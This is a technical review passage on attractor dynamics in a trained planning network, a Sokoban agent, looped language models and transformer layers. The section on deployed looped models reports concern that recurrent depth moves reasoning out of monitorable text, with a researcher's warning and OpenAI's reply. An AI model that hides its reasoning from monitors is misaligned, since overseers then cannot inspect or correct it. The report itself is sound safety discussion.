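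According to the paper's summary, the trained solution precisely recapitulates the spacetime attractor in representation, dynamics and connectivity, but the match in dynamics is looser. The researchers gave the networks a maze with two good routes and stimulated the representation of one location on the slightly worse route. Weak stimulation had no effect. Strong stimulation switched the whole plan, including steps it did not directly target, which is good evidence that recurrent connections link the steps. When the stimulation stopped, the hand-built model stayed with the new route, while the trained networks returned to the original one. The trained networks therefore had a single stable state in that setting, rather than two coexisting attractors.

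Unlike the hand-built model, the trained networks could carry out six moves without the reward map, which they received only while planning. These moves took 60 updates, or 12 time constants. Without recurrent input, activity would have decayed long before the end, so the networks must have stored the plan, or enough information to reconstruct it, in their recurrent activity. This does not show that each stage of the shifting plan is close to a fixed point, since a chain of transient states could also carry the plan.

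The solution also depended on the task. Networks trained on easier problems, with a fixed or moving goal, did not reliably represent future locations, and they solved those problems with smaller weights and lower activity. Researchers would therefore be more likely to find this code in an animal that had faced rewards that change from moment to moment. Jensen and colleagues propose such experiments, including stimulating the neurons that represent one future step to see whether behaviour changes at the corresponding delay. Existing recordings do not test the theory directly.

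Recurrent networks can also plan in other ways. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), an agent simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. *REMI* (2025) instead steps a grid-cell code towards a remembered goal, so the network represents the route one position at a time. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the simultaneous representation of several steps with a different model, based on probabilistic inference. Because that representation is not unique to the spacetime attractor, evidence about the connections and the response to stimulation will matter more for telling the models apart.

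### Plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied agent for it is a recurrent network called DRC, trained by reinforcement learning without a model of the game. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the network updates this state three times before every move.

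Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear classifiers to predict from the hidden state at a square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The decoded plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps. They then altered the hidden state to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of trials for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded far less often.

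Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels of the hidden state encode the plan directly. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. When the researchers erased what 59 such channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels still caused a drop of 41 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference.

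Some weights extend a planned path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and removes it, so an alternative can replace it. When two routes are equally good, channels for different directions at the same square inhibit each other until only one remains active. Removing the connections between two of these channels left both routes active, which is direct evidence that the inhibition selects the route.

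Like the spacetime attractor, the Sokoban agent's network represents a whole route at once, encodes possible moves in the connections between neighbouring locations, and settles conflicts by inhibition. The two differ mainly in how they represent time. The spacetime attractor has a separate group of units for each future move, whereas the Sokoban agent has only short-term and long-term channels. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

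The spacetime attractor and the Sokoban agent also both prefer short routes without measuring their length. In the spacetime attractor, the shorter route has the larger basin. In the Sokoban agent, a shorter path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They consider the agent an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. They also note that its plan channels do not encode the small penalty per move in its training reward.

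These results don't establish that a finished plan is an attractor. The board stays in view throughout, so the input could maintain the plan, and Bush and colleagues repeated part of their intervention at every step instead of pushing the network once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent sometimes paces back and forth while its plan stabilises. This is consistent with a network settling towards a fixed point, but the plan could equally stabilise because a search has finished. The spacetime attractor suggests a direct test, which is to hold the board still, briefly push the settled plan towards an equally good route, and see which route remains after the push ends.

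## Language models that repeat the same layers

The Sokoban agent updates its hidden state three times before each move, while the board stays the same. Some language models similarly run text through the same layers several times before producing the next word.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. Both steps usually add their results to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

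An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once, and each layer has its own weights, so the rule that changes the state differs from step to step. A looped language model applies one block of layers repeatedly. If z(r) is the residual stream of all the tokens after r loops and x is the prompt, then

z(r+1) = F(z(r); x)

The block F and the prompt x stay the same from loop to loop. This makes the model a true dynamical system, with loops as its time steps and the prompt as a constant input. At a fixed point, F(z; x) = z. Because time moves in steps, the point is stable if the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there all have magnitudes below 1. (In some designs the prompt enters only once, as the starting state z(0), and F then has no input at all.)

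### Fixed points, orbits and drifts in Huginn

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the prompt into an embedding e, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random numbers, and each pass through the loop receives e and the previous state. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. The number of passes varied randomly during training and averaged about 32. Training rewarded only correct predictions of the next token, so it did not directly encourage the state to settle.

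Geiping and colleagues ran 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. This distance has to reach zero at loop 128, but the way it changes before then shows how the state moves. A converging state comes close early and stays close, a drifting one keeps approaching until the end, and an orbiting one repeatedly moves closer and further away.

They found all three patterns. Many tokens converged to a fixed point, though the key words of a question converged more slowly. The token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette went into an orbit. The word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. When they restarted the loop from different random states, each token showed the same pattern. They suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that the model could use a slider to count loops, but these are guesses from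 the shapes of a few paths.

### Convergence in four looped models

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, repeated the distance measurement on four models, using 256 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Prompt enters | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Over 128 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | Every loop | 4 | 32 on average | Converges |
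| Retrofitted Llama | Every loop | 6 | 32 | Converges |
| Parcae | Every loop | 6 | 8 on average | Converges |
| Ouro | Once | 24 | 4 | Drifts |

(Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary transformer that its developers converted to a looped one.)

When the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it does too, but these points generally differ between layers. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that adds 3 to a number and one that halves the result. From any starting value, repeating the loop brings the first layer's output toward 6 and the second's toward 3. The state then keeps alternating between 6 and 3, while each layer's output stays the same from one loop to the next. Similarly, the residual stream of Retrofitted Llama traced a closed path through its six layers and repeated it on every loop.

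Attention patterns converge when the states do. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a layer's attention pattern from one loop to the next is at most a constant times the change in its residual stream. In the converging models, each layer therefore ends up attending to the same tokens on every loop. Even Ouro's patterns were similar from loop to loop for the first eight loops, but they drifted later.

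The layers also divided the work much as the layers of an ordinary transformer do. Some spread information widely between tokens, while later ones mostly refined the next-token prediction. This sequence repeated on every loop. Ouro and Parcae developed the sequence without starting from an ordinary transformer. Huginn's pattern, however, was unlike that of any ordinary model in the comparison.

Orbits and sliders were very rare. In Huginn, between 0.01 and 0.14 per cent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, depending on the instructions placed before the problem. The highest rate came with the long description of an AI assistant that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots. In Retrofitted Llama, the rate rounded to zero. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for these categories by eye and warn that the exact rates depend on them. Orbits were still rare at every setting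 they tried.

The results are less clear-cut under a looser definition of settling. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) counted a token as settled if its state changed less than a quarter as much per loop at the end as at the start. In the three models that receive the prompt on every loop, 98 to 100 per cent of tokens settled. Among models that receive it once, the share was 10 to 19 per cent in a small version of Ouro and 93 to 96 per cent in a larger one. But they ran Ouro for only six loops, which is too few to show that a state would stop changing.

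### Why the prompt has to come back in

The effect of supplying the prompt on every loop, known as input injection, is easiest to see with a single number:

z(r+1) = a z(r) + b

Here a is the fraction of the state that carries over and b is the contribution of the prompt. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a start at 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, while a start at −6 gives −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. Both approach 2. A prompt that contributes b = 3 leads to 6 instead. The prompt thus determines where the state settles, and the starting point stops mattering. The other combinations are less useful:

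| Carry-over | Prompt on every loop | Prompt only as the starting state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.5 | Settles at a value set by the prompt | Falls to zero, whatever the prompt was |
| a = 1 | Grows by b on every loop | Stays at its starting value |

The bottom row is the discrete-time version of the line attractor. A nonlinear loop could instead hold the prompt with many separate basins, as a Hopfield network does, but it would need a basin for every prompt that requires a different answer.

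For a whole model, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

z(r+1) = A z(r) + B e + nonlinear terms

where A and B are matrices. If one ignores the nonlinear terms, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. A loop without injection has A equal to the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, A is part of a learned matrix, and standard random starting weights put its spectral radius below 1 in a large model (at about 0.82 for one common choice).

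In trained models, the measured values were 0.24 for Huginn and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2. At 0.5, ten loops would reduce the influence of the starting state to about 0.1 per cent. The linear equation applies only to Parcae and the retrofitted models. Huginn and Ouro rescale the residual stream, and the equation omits this rescaling, so Huginn's 0.24 does not explain its stability. Even where the equation applies, attention and the feedforward networks also affect stability through the nonlinear terms.

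Two experiments test the explanation more directly. In untrained 12-layer models, every design was unstable without the injection. Adding it stabilised most of them, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps, so the missing injection is probably not the only reason Ouro drifts. Blayney and colleagues also replaced A with a single number ρ in small versions of Parcae, trained them with at most 16 loops, and then ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed bounded and the predictions stayed about as good, but with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

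Stability affects whether extra loops reduce a model's accuracy. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the small Ouro model for six loops instead of the four it was trained on, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. Huginn's accuracy rose from 0.454 after one loop to 0.620 and then levelled off.

### Solving for the equilibrium

If the loop is going to converge anyway, a program can look for the fixed point directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built language models this way and called them Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output y₀. A smaller network T then refines it, and a numerical solver searches for the state y* that satisfies

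y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver stops when another step would barely change the state, so the number of steps can vary.

This also makes training cheaper. A looped model normally has to store the states from many loops to work out how each weight affected the result. At a fixed point, a small change in the weights has a direct effect B on the state, which the next loop turns into JB, the one after into J²B, and so on, where J is the Jacobian. The total is

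B + JB + J²B + … = (I − J)⁻¹B

and every term depends only on the endpoint. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad keep just the first term. In a small model, using the whole sum improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 34.05 to 33.91, and required 4.8 times as much memory.

At 770 million parameters, their model did better than both a standard transformer and Parcae:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on Lambada | Core benchmark score |
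| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.4 |
| Parcae | 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.1 |
| Attractor Model | 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.8 |
| Transformer, twice the training text | 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.5 |

Lower perplexity is better, and Lambada tests predictions that depend on a long passage. The paper's summary says the 770M model outperforms the 1.3B transformer, which it does on Lambada and the Core score but not on held-out text. Training took 25 to 31 per cent less computation than Parcae needed.

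The approach also worked on puzzles. Trained on about 1,000 examples, a version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 per cent of hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of hard mazes. A version with 7 million parameters solved 54.3 and 46.7 per cent. An existing looped model did much better at that size but failed completely at 27 million parameters.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also tested using y₀ only as the starting state. In a 60-million-parameter model, 12.4 per cent of tokens converged within the allowed steps, compared with 99.7 per cent when T received y₀ at every step. Perplexity rose from 34 to 52. The single-number example suggests that this happens because a loop without injection loses the prompt if it converges to one point, so training has to trade convergence against retaining the prompt.

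Surprisingly, the language models work almost as well without the solver once they are trained. The first network learns to produce an output so close to the fixed point that skipping the refinement makes performance only slightly worse, and hardly at all in the largest model. The attractor therefore helps mainly during training, by giving the first network a better target.

### When each token converges

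Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured convergence token by token in Huginn. They counted a token as converged once the change in its state fell below 2 per cent per loop and stayed there. Later tokens often converged before earlier ones, even though later tokens attend to earlier ones and not the reverse. The correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it took to converge was only 0.14.

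The evidence is mixed on whether slower convergence indicates a harder problem. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop when its prediction had almost stopped changing, and it took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Olszowiec and colleagues compared five difficulty levels within one set of mathematics problems, and the share of settled tokens varied across the levels by less than 3 percentage points in any model. Their models also usually reached a prediction long before the state settled. In six of the eight models, the top choice for 76 to 89 per cent of generated tokens was final after one loop. Huginn was slower, with 33 per cent final after one loop and 90 per cent after 8 to 11 loops.

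Huang and colleagues used convergence to save memory. When a transformer generates text, it stores vectors for every earlier token so that attention can read them later. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. If the earlier tokens' states have converged, the set from the last loop should be able to replace the others. Keeping only that set therefore also tests whether the model needs the intermediate states on the way to the fixed point.

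They tried keeping only the vectors stored in the last loop on their own models of 1.6 billion parameters, which ran two layers five times with one further layer at each end. In a model trained with exactly five loops every time, this cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. In a model trained with varying numbers of loops, it changed the average score on other benchmarks by at most 0.4 points and reduced the space taken up by stored vectors to a third. Because the loops converged, the program could also reuse saved endpoints, which halved the time for part of each reinforcement-learning update. Using a small network to predict the endpoints made reading long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast, but at that speed the benchmark score fell by 4.5 points.

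The looped model scored 60.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 51.1 for an ordinary transformer with four layers and 61.5 for one with twelve. Training it took 2.7 times as much computation as training the four-layer model and slightly more than training the twelve-layer one. Looping therefore gave most of the benefit of twelve layers with the weights of four, which saved memory but not computation.

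### A settled answer or a stored memory

In the models that converge, the state settles to a single fixed point set by the prompt. The prompt remains an input on every loop, so the dynamics are not effectively autonomous in Khona and Fiete's sense. Unlike a network with a continuous attractor, these models cannot hold their state once the prompt is removed. They are closer to the contracting networks of O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella.

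The perturbation evidence fits this reading. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state. Models that received the prompt on every loop still produced answers of about the same quality when the noise was many times larger than the state itself, though the wording often changed. Models that received the prompt only once broke down at much lower noise levels, because the noise had overwritten their only copy of it. The recovery looks like a return to an attractor, but the models that recovered were given the prompt throughout, and these models always start from random numbers anyway. A more telling experiment would replace e with a neutral embedding after the state has settled. The model would have its own memory of the answer if that answer survived many more loops. If every prompt then led to the same state, the answer had depended on continued input from the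 prompt.

Huginn normally starts its loop from fresh random numbers for each token, so the loop's state does not carry over between tokens. Information about earlier tokens comes from the text itself and from the stored vectors that attention reads. The loop can instead start from the previous token's final state, but this saves only one or two iterations.

Of the circuits described earlier, the planning network of Jensen and colleagues is the most similar to looped models, since it also needs its input to maintain the state it has settled into. But that network can have two stable routes for the same input, whereas restarting Huginn gave no sign of competing answers. Apart from rare orbits, looped models settle in a similar way to neural attractors, but the settled state serves a different purpose.

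### Looping in deployed models

Developers have openly released several looped models, most of them small. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, runs its 22 layers only twice, which leaves little time for its state to converge. If each pass carried over half of the error, a quarter of the starting error would remain after the second pass.

Much less is public about the largest commercial models. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, which developers can monitor, but looping allows more computation between one written word and the next. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety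 to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits how much the models can loop, but they may still do so, since 32 layers run twice are as deep as 64 layers run once. OpenAI had not confirmed the architecture when it released Astra. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's states get close to a fixed point without knowing how many loops it runs and whether the prompt is fed in again on each loop.

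## Ordinary transformers, with layers or generated text as time

An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once per token, so it has no repeated block whose state could settle. Researchers still treat it as a dynamical system by following either a token's residual stream, with each layer as a time step, or the generated text, with each new token as a time step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call these paths vertical and horizontal. Both need some adjustment to fit the usual definition of an attractor.

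### What an attractor can mean in a transformer

Across layers, the residual stream h follows

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

where F_l is what layer l adds. Because F_l differs from layer to layer, a state that layer 10 would leave alone will generally move at layer 11. The process also ends after a few dozen steps, whereas the usual definition of an attractor assumes a constant rule and a long run.

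States can still converge on one another even if they never settle. Suppose each layer moves a number halfway towards a target, and every layer has a different target. Two starting values of 10 and −6 are 16 apart, and after five layers they are 0.5 apart, whatever the targets are. The number keeps moving as the target changes, but in later layers its value depends very little on where it started.

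Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, define a basin as the set of states that the remaining layers turn into the same output. They call it "operational and finite-horizon" to distinguish it from a true basin of attraction. They switched off attention's contribution from earlier tokens in a GPT-style model, starting at a chosen layer. The output generally changed less when they started at a later layer, though the effect varied a lot from token to token. They conclude that attention combines most of the context in the early layers, while the feedforward networks refine the result. But starting later also disturbs fewer layers, so some of this decline would appear in almost any deep network.

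With generated text as time, the rule stays the same at every step, and the state is the text itself. A transformer has no other memory from one token to the next, because the text determines the vectors it stores for attention. The text keeps growing, so it can't return to an earlier state. If the model reads only the last L tokens, however, that window can repeat. A model that always picks the most likely token must then end up in a cycle, because the number of possible windows is finite. But with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10^5000 windows, so a model could write for longer than anyone would run it without repeating one. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the nearest equivalent of an attractor is a group of texts that it enters easily and seldom leaves.

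### Rotation and recovery across layers

The idea of applying neuroscience's methods to layers comes partly from experiments on motor cortex. The forum post *Transformer dynamics* cites experiments in which a light stimulus pushed activity off its path and the activity then returned to it. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 32 layers. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, before every attention step and every feedforward step. This gave 64 measurements for each of the stream's 4,096 numbers, which they call units.

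Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's value against its gradient, which is how fast the value was changing from one measurement to the next. The average unit made 10.74 rotations, but this fell to about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Many of the loops spiralled outwards, and the researchers compare them to unstable periodic orbits.

The shuffle is a weak control, because plotting a value against its gradient produces rotations by itself. While a value rises, its gradient is positive, so the point is in the upper half of the plot and moves right; while it falls, the point is in the lower half and moves left. Any value that goes up and down therefore circles clockwise, even if it follows a random walk. A shuffled sequence would circle too if its gradients were recalculated. The result of about zero suggests that each value kept its old gradient in the shuffle, which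 would remove the match between gradient and direction of movement that causes the circling. A random walk with steps of the same size would be a better comparison.

They also trained a network to compress the 4,096 numbers into two and reconstruct the originals from them. In these two dimensions, the average path first curved and then straightened, with longer steps between later layers. This describes the path but doesn't show whether the state would return to it if disturbed.

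The perturbation experiment is more informative. At layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream's state to points on a grid across the plane in which it varied most. They then followed the state over the next 12 measurements where enough layers remained. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those moved at layer 31 recovered even less well. The paper's summary places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but states moved at the first layer were among the worst at recovering.

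The state can return like this only if the layers' updates depend on the displacement. If every layer added the same vector regardless of the state, the displacement would never shrink. If each layer cancelled a fifth of the remaining displacement, 26 per cent would be left after six layers. However, the experiment used a single prompt, and the move also replaced everything outside the plane with its average value. Attention may also have helped by copying information back from any earlier tokens that the move left intact. In that case the state recovered because the prompt was still available, much as in the looped models that received the prompt on every loop.

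### Comparing trained and untrained layers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian of every layer in OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages of text. For OLMo, whose developers have released weights from several stages of training, they used an untrained copy as a control. The copy has the same layers and connections but random weights, so it shows what the architecture does without training.

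About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each describing a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. The paper presents this as evidence that trained transformers pass information through rotating patterns at every depth. But a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 independent random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which leaves 98.8 per cent complex. The high proportion of complex eigenvalues is therefore not evidence that training produced the rotations.

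Another result does pass the test. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small displacement at an early layer affects the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this product by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i²/Σ_j σ_j²

Here σ_i is the factor by which the layers stretch displacements in direction i. If k directions stretch equally and the rest vanish, the effective rank is k. Across all the layers of Llama it was 6.7, out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. (The paper describes the fall as two orders of magnitude, but that holds only against the untrained figure for a single layer, about 4,006.)

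The cause is non-normality. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not at right angles, so the matrix can amplify some displacements even when all its eigenvalues are small. For example, the matrix [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5] has both eigenvalues at 0.5 but turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Effective rank changed by similar factors in the other two trained models and hardly changed in the untrained one. Llama's late layers looked closer to normal, but mainly because the residual stream carries most of the state past them unchanged.

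Training therefore makes the network sensitive to only a few kinds of displacement. This does not show that the network has an attractor, because effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the stretch factors. For example, four directions with stretch factors of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.2, even though no displacement shrinks.

Jaca and colleagues measured the absolute size of small random displacements in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The displacements grew rapidly over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. They found the same pattern in a second, larger model. So small displacements mostly do not die away across the layers, even if some large ones partly do.

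### Concept attractors

A third way to treat layers as time is to compare prompts that share a topic. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about fictional worlds such as Narnia and Star Wars. By layer 24, the states for questions about the same world lay close together, even when the questions shared hardly any words. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

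Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act like a contracting map applied over and over. To test this, they fit a single map

φ(v) = Mv + t

and choose M, t and the number of repetitions so that the repeated map carries the states at layer 0 to those at the later layer. They require M to shrink all distances. Like the contracting networks described earlier, such a map always has exactly one fixed point, so the attractor follows from the requirement. The fit shows that a contracting map can roughly imitate the change between two layers. Whether the layers themselves contract remains open.

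In practice, they calculate a concept's attractor as the average state of its prompts. This average carries meaning. When they converted the Harry Potter average into words using the model's output layer, the top results included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. They also used averages to block topics on a benchmark where models have to withhold facts about invented authors, rejecting any answer whose state was too similar to an author's average. In the easiest version, the overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 0.48 and the model's general usefulness score did not change. In the hardest version, the overlap fell only to 19.54, and several methods that require training did better.

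All of this works equally well if the averages are just the centres of clusters. An image classifier also gives different pictures of cats similar states, because its output has to be the same for all of them, and this can be explained without an attractor. Questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom also need different answers, so the model cannot permanently lose the differences between them. To look for attraction, one could push a Star Wars state part of the way towards Narnia at an early layer. If there are basins, there should be a border between them, which plain clusters would not predict. Small pushes should then shrink over the following layers, and pushes beyond the border should carry the state to the Narnia cluster.

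### Attention as one step of an associative memory

Attention has a more exact connection with attractors. A classical Hopfield network can hold only about 0.138 random patterns per unit. Later versions use a more sharply peaked energy, which lets the number of patterns grow exponentially with the number of units. Ramsauer and colleagues (2021), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, gave a version with continuous values. If the stored patterns are ξ_1, ξ_2 and so on, and x is the current state, one update is

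x_new = Σ_i p_i ξ_i, where p_i = exp(β ξ_i·x)/Σ_j exp(β ξ_j·x)

The new state is a weighted average of the patterns, with more weight on those that resemble the current state. The number β sets how strongly the update favours the best match.

Attention performs the same calculation. Each token produces a vector called a query, which corresponds to x, and the tokens it can attend to produce keys, which correspond to the stored patterns. β is usually 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. Attention then averages another set of vectors, the values, which are the stored patterns after a further linear transformation. The "memories" therefore come from the tokens in the current text and change with every prompt.

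A Hopfield network, however, repeats the update until the state stops changing. The difference is clear with two stored patterns, +1 and −1, for which the update becomes

x_new = tanh(βx)

With β = 2, the stable states are +0.96 and −0.96, the same as in the single self-exciting unit described at the start. A cue of 0.2 gives 0.38 after one update, then 0.64, 0.86, 0.94 and finally 0.96. One update moves the state toward the memory but leaves it far away. With β = 0.5, repeated updates lead to 0, the average of the two patterns. With β = 10, a single update already gives 0.96, close to the stable state near 1.

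Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update nearly retrieves a stored pattern when the patterns are far enough apart. A transformer may therefore retrieve a clear match in one step. It then adds the result to the residual stream, and the next layer uses new queries and keys. Because the transformer doesn't repeat the same update on the same patterns, the equivalence between attention and the Hopfield update does not mean that a transformer settles into memories.

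### Circles and curves inside language models

Language models also contain shapes that look like those of neural attractors. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that several models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year in the same way. A circle suits the days because Monday follows Sunday. Adding two days to Monday corresponds to turning two sevenths of the way around.

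The researchers tested whether the models use the circle by asking them which day comes a given number of days after another. While Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B computed the answer, the researchers replaced the part of the state that encoded the starting day with another day's position on the circle. The answers shifted towards the correct day for the new starting point, so later layers use the position to compute the answer.

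This is good evidence for a circular representation, but it is no evidence for a ring attractor. In the similar experiment on the fly's compass, a laser moved the bump and the circuit held it at its new position. In the language model, the change only had to last until later layers used it, and the residual stream carries any change forward unless a layer cancels it. To test for a ring attractor, one would also have to push the state off the circle and see whether the layers return it.

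Curved shapes should be interpreted with the same caution. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes text with lines of fixed width, it keeps track of the number of characters in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and uses attention to compare it with the line width. The model can calculate each position from the text, so it doesn't need to hold one over time.

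### Cortex and language models compared

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (Thornhill, 2026) compares brains and language models directly. Thornhill starts from the premise that a feedforward network can reproduce any recurrent network's behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show how a system reaches a decision. In August 2026 he reported that the neural population's own dynamics dominated in every recording he analysed, while input dominated in five language models, a difference he called categorical.

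The method, the Kempner Institute's *InputDSA*, fits a linear model with two parts:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the state x changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the measured input u. Comparing the two effects gives the share of the next state that comes from the input. Thornhill applied this method to published recordings from rats and monkeys, and to versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as they generated answers in several steps.

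For his best control, he trained 144 artificial networks with six known wiring designs, some recurrent and some feedforward, and matched them for size and accuracy. An eigenvalue-based measure he had chosen in advance separated the recurrent designs from the feedforward ones. The method can therefore detect a difference in wiring when the task is the same, but the brains and the language models were doing different tasks.

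The comparison is also uneven, because an experimenter knows everything that enters a language model but only a little of what enters a patch of cortex. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modelling neural recordings, points out that inputs left out of a model can look like intrinsic dynamics. For example, an unmeasured smell that faded slowly could pass for a line attractor in the hypothalamus. Unmeasured signals from elsewhere in the brain could likewise make the cortex's own dynamics seem stronger than they are. Even when the stimuli are known, it can be unclear how much of the activity comes from inputs and how much from intrinsic dynamics. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, recurrent and input-based models of context fitted the same recordings equally well.

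Whether a language model is classified as input-driven or autonomous depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. The model is driven from outside almost by definition if those tokens count as input, but the whole process is autonomous if the text counts as part of the system, since nothing enters after the prompt. Thornhill acknowledged this dependence in an October summary. When he matched the number of input dimensions for one rat dataset and two Qwen models, each kept its original classification, but he no longer treats the distances between brains and models as comparable.

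He also looked for a change at the moment of commitment in rat recordings from Luo and colleagues, who had already found a switch from input-driven to autonomous dynamics. The autonomous part grew in 75 of 115 sessions, and its average change was positive in 10 of 12 rats. Treating each rat as one observation gave p ≈ 0.1, so the evidence from this method alone is weak. In the language models, none of 54 tests across generated tokens showed a significant rise, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small one.

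Even strong intrinsic dynamics would not establish an attractor. The fitted equation is linear, so it cannot contain two separate stable choices, and, as Thornhill notes, it cannot distinguish a recurrent circuit from a chain of cells that pass activity forward. The comparison does support the conclusion that ordinary transformers lack the recurrence within a layer that cortex has, but this is already known from their design.

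### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Repeated paraphrasing comes closest to the strict definition. The model rewrites a passage, then receives only its own rewrite with the same instruction. The rule is constant, the state is one passage of text, and that passage can return to an earlier form.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the passages often ended up alternating between two versions, which in the terms used here is a limit cycle with a period of two steps. Chytas and Singh cite this result, as do Jaca and colleagues. The cycles still appeared when the researchers made the models' choices more random, or alternated between different prompts and models. This persistence matters because an attracting cycle must survive small changes. With randomness, the wording need not repeat exactly, so the cycle becomes a tendency to return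 to similar versions.

A perturbation test would change a few words in one version and continue paraphrasing. If the same two versions come back, they have a basin of attraction. Larger changes could show how wide it is.

### Small changes in a chain of reasoning

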